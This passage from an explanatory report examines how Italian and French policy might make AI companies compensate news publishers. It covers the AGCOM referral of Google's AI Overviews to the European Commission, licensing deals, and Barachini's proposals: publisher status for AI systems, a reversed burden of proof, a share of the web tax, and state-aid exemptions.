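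Unlike a copyright claim, this route doesn't require FIEG to show that a summary copied anybody's wording, because under the act the largest search engines must assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to media pluralism. But the act gives publishers no right to a fee. The Commission could make Google change its summaries, which might bring readers back. It could also fine Google, but newspapers would not receive the money.

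AGCOM's board voted on 29 April 2026 to refer the complaint to the European Commission, according to its *Richiesta alla Commissione europea ai sensi dell'articolo 65, comma 2* (2026). Giomi again voted against, according to GizChina's *AGCOM vs Google, the clash over the use of AI in search*. Reuters reported that Google had no immediate comment.

In its annual report in July, AGCOM said that summarising journalism without adequate consent and payment, and the resulting fall in traffic, could pose a systemic risk to pluralism. It had also set up voluntary talks between platforms and publishers on transparency and fair payment, which might also cover AI, with a first meeting on 15 July, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*. AGCOM acknowledged that the talks were limited because most of the issues fall under EU authority.

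The referral is the latest formal step in the Italian complaint, and the Commission will decide whether to open proceedings under the act. In October, FIEG joined book publishers and broadcasters in a campaign for fair competition and copyright protection, on behalf of a sector worth €13.2 billion, according to Spot and Web's *Editori, radio e TV fanno fronte comune* (2026). Burnod's *Google AI Overview* (2026) reports that a coalition of French media publishers filed its own complaint with the Commission about AI Overviews and AI Mode on 30 October. The Commission had already opened a separate antitrust investigation in December 2025 into Google's use of publishers' content for AI.

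Google disputes that its AI features are draining traffic from the web. Its head of search, Liz Reid, wrote in August 2025 that total clicks from ordinary search results to websites had stayed relatively stable over the previous year. But newspapers could still have lost clicks if other kinds of site gained them. Engage's *Google aggiorna AI Overviews e AI Mode* (2026) reports that Google has since announced more prominent links to websites in both products. That may help, but measuring how much would require figures for Italian news sites from before and after the change. Google has the best data on this, and the Commission can demand it under the Digital Services Act.

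### Licences, and who gets a share

Some publishers have made deals without waiting for a court or regulator. In 2021, Google signed agreements with a group of Italian publishers, including RCS MediaGroup and Il Sole 24 Ore, to pay for articles in its News Showcase product. In September 2024, OpenAI announced a partnership with GEDI to include GEDI's journalism in ChatGPT, with links to the original articles. RCS, which publishes *Corriere della Sera*, announced a partnership with OpenAI that autumn.

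AI developers can cite these deals as evidence that the market works. They can also cite the opt-out and argue that a compulsory fee would make them pay for copying that the law already allows. This legal argument is strong when applied to training but weaker when applied to AI search summaries.

The deals also favour publishers with the most bargaining power. A national newspaper can offer a well-known name and a huge archive, while a local paper may have the only reporter at the town council but little that an AI company would negotiate for separately. Small digital publications have the same problem. In principle, fair remuneration helps small publishers more than the deals do, because any publisher can demand negotiations and then turn to AGCOM. But publishers with large audiences receive more under the formula, and a small one may decide that its fee would not cover the cost of the case.

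In November 2024, Italy's privacy regulator warned GEDI, a large publisher, that sharing its archives with OpenAI under a licence could break data protection law, because newspaper archives contain a lot of personal information about the people in their stories.

Journalists depend on what their employers negotiate. The EU directive entitles authors to an "appropriate share" of publishers' revenue from the press publishers' right, and Italy has set that share at a modest 2% to 5%. Publishers can argue that they bear the costs and risks of running a newspaper and already pay staff reporters a salary. FNSI, the journalists' union, has to pursue the matter with FIEG, which represents publishers in negotiations over the national journalists' contract. Both sides benefit when platforms pay, but their interests conflict over how to divide the money.

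AGCOM's formula also treats staff and freelances differently. A publisher can earn a higher rate by employing more journalists under national collective contracts. AGCOM says it gives this criterion significant weight partly because publishers must pass on a share of the fee. Freelances do not count towards the rate, although they are entitled to a share when a platform uses their articles. Voluntary AI licences could leave both groups worse off, because the guaranteed share applies to fair remuneration under Article 43-bis. Szpunar places AI training outside the press publishers' right, so if a publisher sells its archive for training, its journalists may have to rely on their contracts for a share of the money.

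## What does Barachini propose now, and would it work?

Of the several proposals Barachini made in 2026, giving newspapers a share of Italy's web tax could bring them money soonest, but it would not charge any company for using an article. The proposal aimed most directly at AI training would reverse the burden of proof, but it would help only publishers that had a right to refuse the copying.

### AI systems as publishers

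In May, Barachini said that he considers AI systems publishers and that they must therefore follow the same rules as other publishers. Zazoom carried the remark from the Italian media magazine Prima Comunicazione. On 24 November, he again asked for platforms to have the same responsibility, rules and burdens, Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor reported.

He did not specify the rules, but Italian press law indicates roughly what they would be. A newspaper must register with the local court and name a responsible editor, who can face criminal charges for negligently letting a defamatory article through. It must publish corrections from people it has written about. News publishers also enter AGCOM's register of communications companies. Under these rules, an AI company would need an editor responsible for millions of answers that nobody checks before users read them. Barachini could reply that a newspaper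 can't excuse a false story by saying it had no time to check it.

Parliament would have to pass a law, and Italy would then have trouble applying it to the companies he has in mind. Many of them have their EU base in Ireland, and under the EU's e-commerce directive an online service answers mainly to the member state where it is established. In May 2024, in cases brought by Google, Amazon, Airbnb and others, the Court of Justice ruled that Italy could not make online intermediaries based elsewhere in the EU join AGCOM's register, report on their finances or pay the regulator a contribution. A general law declaring AI systems to be publishers would probably meet the same objection.

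EU rules on intermediaries' liability are less of an obstacle. The Digital Services Act protects companies that host content that users supply from liability until they know it is illegal, and stops governments from making them monitor everything. A chatbot composes its own answers, so its provider probably can't rely on these protections, although the Court of Justice has not settled the question. If that is right, an AI company may already be liable under ordinary law for a defamatory answer, and publisher status would mainly add the editor, the registration and the duty to correct.

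A more basic weakness of the proposal is that publisher status would not require AI companies to pay newspapers. It would raise the companies' costs and might make their answers more careful, but publishers rewrite one another's stories every day and owe nothing for it as long as they don't copy the wording.

### Reversing the burden of proof

On 17 June, Barachini said Italy was considering with France whether to reverse the burden of proof, according to an Askanews report carried by Zazoom. Platforms would have to show that they had not trained AI on rights holders' work, whereas now the rights holders have to show that the training took place.

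France already has a bill. Senator Laure Darcos and colleagues brought it after national talks between AI companies and rights holders had failed to produce a shared solution, according to the Sénat's *Présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels par les fournisseurs d'IA*. The version in the Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi relative à l'instauration d'une présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels* (2026) works as follows:

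1. The owner of a protected work brings a civil case and produces a clue (*indice*) from the AI system's development, deployment or output.
2. If the clue makes it plausible that the provider used the work, the court presumes that it did.
3. The provider can rebut the presumption by proving otherwise.

This is milder than what Barachini described, because the owner must still find a clue. It would also apply to cases already before the courts.

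Maurel (2026), the deputy who reported on the bill for the Assembly's culture committee, gives examples of clues in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires culturelles*. They are proof that a developer used pirate libraries, a model's ability to recite long passages, and output that resembles a work or imitates its style. Maurel calls the presumption a second-best substitute for full transparency, which only EU legislators can impose. The EU's template for training summaries requires large developers to list only the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, ranked by how much content they took. A small local paper could easily fall outside that list.

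If a chatbot reproduced several distinctive sentences from such a paper's report on a council meeting, the court would presume that the developer had used the article. To rebut this, the developer could search its training data for the article, and a court-appointed expert could check the search without revealing the data to the newspaper. Showing that the developer never visited the paper's website would not be enough, since another site may have republished the article. The developer might also show that the sentences came from a news agency whose text several papers had printed.

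Alexandre Rudoni, a lawyer at Hogan Lovells Cadwalader, argues in Journal du Net's *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026) that this kind of rebuttal is impossible, because nobody can prove that a given text had no effect on the billions of numbers, called parameters, that make up a trained model. He adds that works in the same genre or on the same theme nearly always resemble each other, so owners could trigger the presumption with little more than an allegation. Maurel replies that developers choose their data and should be able to trace it, as companies in other industries must.

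Maurel is more convincing where the developer kept its data, because the search would cover the data and not the parameters. But a developer that deleted its copies after mining them, as the text and data mining exception requires, might have nothing left to search. It could keep a log of sources and digital fingerprints of the texts in future, but that would not help with models it has already trained. Rudoni's point about resemblance is also strong for news, where many articles report the same facts in similar words. Thevenot (2026), in *Amendement n° AC15*, proposed requiring several serious and consistent clues instead of one, which would address much of Rudoni's objection.

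Rudoni also asks why a presumption is necessary if an expert, whom the owner can already request, can settle the matter. Italian courts can similarly order a defendant to produce documents once the owner has offered serious evidence for its claim, and can draw conclusions from an unjustified refusal. The presumption would still change the result when the evidence stays unclear, because the developer, not the owner, would then lose the point. Maurel expects that prospect to push developers into buying licences before anyone sues, while Rudoni expects opportunistic lawsuits, and both could happen.

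Even if the presumption applied, it would establish only that the developer used the work, as the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court and the government's legal adviser, stressed in its opinion of 19 March, which Maurel summarises. A judge must still decide whether the use was unlawful, so a newspaper that never opted out would usually gain nothing. In *Amendement n° AC8*, Bothorel (2026) proposed limiting the presumption to owners who had opted out. This would exclude many claims that are likely to fail anyway, but also claims over pirated copies, which the mining exception doesn't cover even without an opt-out.

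#### Whether Italy could do it alone

The Conseil d'État thought that France could act without the EU, because member states set their own rules of evidence where EU law has not done so. It relied partly on a 2017 ruling in which the Court of Justice let national judges infer from circumstantial evidence that a vaccine had caused an illness, but ruled out a presumption that would apply automatically whenever certain facts were present. That limit came from a directive that puts the burden of proof on the injured person. EU copyright law has no equally explicit rule, so the limit may not apply to copyright, but the ruling is still a reason to let judges weigh each clue.

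Critics say EU law already covers the field. *Amendement n° AC4* (Bothorel, 2026) proposed deleting the bill's only article, citing the French bar council's arguments, including that EU rules are already harmonised. *Amendement n° AC9* (Bothorel, 2026) would have exempted any provider that met the AI Act's transparency duties. The committee rejected AC9, which would have left rights holders dependent on summaries that Maurel considers inadequate.

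Italy could probably act alone. The e-commerce directive's rule about where a company is established does not apply to copyright, which makes this proposal easier to defend than publisher status. Law 132/2025 rules out AI duties beyond the AI Act, but a rule of evidence is arguably not such a duty, and the Italian Parliament can amend its own law. Italy would probably introduce the rule by amending its 1941 copyright law. A shared EU rule would still be better for publishers that want to sue in several countries. In a non-binding resolution of 10 March 2026, the European Parliament called for a rebuttable presumption that would cover the use of content in AI answers as well as in training, where companies are not fully transparent.

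#### Where the French bill stands

The Senate passed the bill unanimously on 8 April, and the Assembly's culture committee approved it unchanged in June, but the full Assembly failed to reach it on 11 June. LaScam, a society that represents authors, blamed the politician Gabriel Attal for an organised "abandonment" (Burnod, *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos*, 2026). The bill returned in the autumn, and the committee voted for a compromise amendment on 18 November, according to Burnod, so any final law may differ from the June text. The Assembly ran out of time again the next day (Journal du Net, *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée*, 2026).

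Opponents had lobbied hard. Satellifacts' *PPL Darcos / IA et droit d'auteur* (2026) names the French AI company Mistral and AFNUM, a digital industry association, among them. The industry warned that some AI models might be withdrawn from France but did not say which, according to Boero's *Les Français privés de certaines IA ?* (2026). Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, would prefer a tax, according to Le Fil IA's *IA et droit d’auteur* (2026), an AI-written digest of an article by the French site Next. A tax would at least give Mistral a predictable cost instead of an unknown number of lawsuits.

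In Italy, the idea is at a much earlier stage. Barachini described it in June as something the two countries were thinking about.

### A share of the web tax

Barachini's main proposal in November also relies on a tax, but one that Italy already collects. He wants the pluralism fund, which supports Italian news media, to receive money from the yearly growth in web tax revenue. Zazoom's *La web tax aiuti i giornali* (2026), relaying a Quotidiano.net interview of 10 November, quotes him as hoping that Forza Italia and Parliament would take up the invitation. He argued that news distributors often have more power than news producers and should help finance them.

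The web tax takes 3% of revenue from certain digital services, mainly targeted advertising, online marketplaces and the sale of user data. It applies only to groups with worldwide revenue of at least €750 million, according to *Le imposte sui servizi digitali in Italia e in Europa*, a comparison by OCPI, a public finance research centre at Milan's Università Cattolica.

The tax raised €637 million in 2025, as Balocco (2026), in *Web tax, gettito record e nodo globale*, reported. Libero 24x7's *Fisco, Unimpresa* gives the growth as 40.1%, which implies about €455 million in 2024:

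*€637 million − €455 million = €182 million*

That would be the sum available if the whole increase went to news. Barachini has sometimes spoken of the increase and sometimes of only part of it, and half would be €91 million. The tax's revenue grew much less the previous year, rising by about €64 million from €391 million in 2023.

Timing may also explain part of the 2025 jump. Italy's 2025 budget law required companies to start paying 30% of the tax in advance each November, instead of paying all of it the following spring. If the €637 million includes the first advance on top of the full bill for 2024, the underlying tax was about €490 million and grew by only about €35 million.

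The fund's income would also depend on how Parliament defines the increase in revenue. If it compared each year with the one before, and revenue stayed at €637 million in 2026, the fund would get nothing for that year. If it always compared revenue with 2024, the fund would get another €182 million. Barachini has called the money a margin that the tax generates every year, which fits the first method better. But publishers would find it hard to plan around a sum that could fall to zero even when tax revenue hadn't fallen.

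#### Why this is a subsidy

Barachini is asking Parliament to spend existing tax revenue differently, so companies would owe the same as they do now. A search engine that summarises thousands of Italian articles and a hotel-booking site that uses none would each still owe €3 million on €100 million of taxable revenue. The cost would fall on the state budget and whatever else the money would have paid for. A chatbot company that earned only from subscriptions might contribute nothing, because the tax does not cover that income.

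Payments to publishers would not depend on whether AI systems had used their work either, because outlets would qualify under the fund's rules. The fund's direct grants go largely to cooperatives and non-profit publishers, although it also pays for wider measures. A large commercial newspaper with a valuable archive could therefore receive less than a small cooperative whose articles no developer wanted.

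Paying the tax would not give a company a copyright licence, so one that infringed copyright before would still infringe it. Platforms would also still owe fair remuneration under Article 43-bis. Keeping these claims helps publishers, but it means the proposal can't settle their dispute with AI companies.

Barachini reasonably describes the plan's purpose as sharing the costs of production. Subsidies can also support reporting that no platform would pay for, but they would make newspapers more dependent on a government they are supposed to scrutinise. Fixed legal criteria for the grants would reduce that risk, though politicians could still change the amount each year. The revenue is also vulnerable to political pressure, because the United States has repeatedly threatened tariffs over digital taxes that fall mainly on its companies.

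#### Support and the budget

Barachini is seeking support from government and opposition parties. The newsagents' association Snag-Confcommercio backs him. Its president, Renato Russo, said that anyone who takes content and sales from publishing must share the costs of the whole supply chain, including distribution and sale, according to an Adnkronos report carried by OlbiaNotizie. Newsagents would presumably want some of the money. The report names no opponent, but the finance ministry would have good reason to resist losing revenue it can now spend freely.

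Barachini said on 23 November that he had taken the idea to the budget talks and that other proposals had similar aims, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor. The budget also contains more conventional help. Italpress' *Editoria, Barachini "In manovra finanziamento per i costi della carta"* (2026) reported that he spoke of money for paper costs and newsroom staff turnover.

As of early December, the web tax proposal was not law. The Chamber's budget committee had begun work on about 700 amendments, and the government and the bill's rapporteurs had until 10 December to present theirs, according to Sky TG24's *Manovra 2027, al via esame emendamenti* (2026). The aim was to bring the budget to the floor on 18 December. The Senate must then also approve it by the end of the year, or Italy will have to run on a provisional budget.

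### Europe, fines and state aid

Barachini also says that only a European response is really workable, because it takes a market of 450 million people to stand up to the platforms. He has praised António Costa, the president of the European Council, for raising the possibility of a digital tax in every member state, Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor reported. In May he went further and suggested taxing AI systems themselves, according to the provincial government of Trento. The revenue would ease the burden of public support for publishing, and he said that support must continue. He complained that Ireland and the Netherlands have different tax rules, and argued that a European approach would avoid further harm to small publishers.

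A levy on AI systems would fit his argument better than the web tax does, since AI companies would pay something new. However, the levy would not depend on whose articles they had used. It would also be slow to adopt, because EU tax laws need every member state's agreement. The European Commission proposed a 3% digital services tax in 2018, and Ireland was among the governments that blocked it. Italy's own web tax is therefore the more practical choice for now, despite what he says about Europe.

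Barachini said on 23 November that fines arrive after five years, Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor reported, and his complaint is reasonable. In June 2021 the Commission opened its case on Google's advertising technology, which many news sites use to sell advertisements, and it fined the company €2.95 billion in September 2025. A newspaper could close in that time, and it receives no part of the fine. But a finding against a company can help publishers sue it for damages, and the threat of a fine gives platforms a reason to obey other rules. AGCOM's power to fine platforms that withhold data helps make the Italian negotiations work. Cost-sharing could supplement fines but would be a poor replacement for them.

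The state-aid proposal would get public money to publishers faster. EU law generally requires governments to notify the Commission of new subsidies to businesses and wait for approval, because subsidies can distort competition. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor reported that Barachini called on 21 October for an exemption for publishing. He said Italy must now go through a very long process and could act much faster if support for publishing were treated like support for culture or research.

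The Commission's general block exemption regulation has long let governments fund many cultural and research projects without prior approval, but its section on culture expressly excluded newspapers and magazines. Changing that is up to the Commission, not Italy's Parliament. There is a good reason for the exclusion, since outside review makes it harder for a government to favour friendly newspapers. An exemption with open criteria and a cap on each grant would keep some of that protection. It would also make the web tax proposal more useful, because a new scheme for spending the money might otherwise have to wait for the Commission's approval.

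### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Who pays | Who receives | What the recipient must prove | How soon money could arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems as publishers | AI companies, through compliance costs and damages | People harmed by unlawful answers | That the answer was unlawful | No fee for publishers at any stage |
| Reversed burden of proof | Developers that lose in court or buy licences | Owners of the works | Ownership, a plausible clue under the French model, and grounds for calling the use unlawful | Probably years through the courts, sooner through licences |
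| Share of the web tax | The state, from a tax that companies already pay | Outlets that qualify for the pluralism fund | Eligibility, but no use of their work | 2027 at the earliest, if Parliament approves it |
| European tax on digital services or AI | Companies the tax covers | Whoever governments choose to support | Depends on the spending rules | Years, because every member state must agree |
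| State-aid exemption | National governments | Publishers that qualify for aid | Eligibility | No new money, but faster payment of aid |

The web tax is the only one of these with a realistic chance of bringing new money in 2027 to a newspaper that never opted out. A newspaper that opted out and can find traces of its articles in a chatbot's answers could eventually gain more from the reversed burden of proof, because damages or a licence fee would depend on its own work rather than on its share of a public fund.
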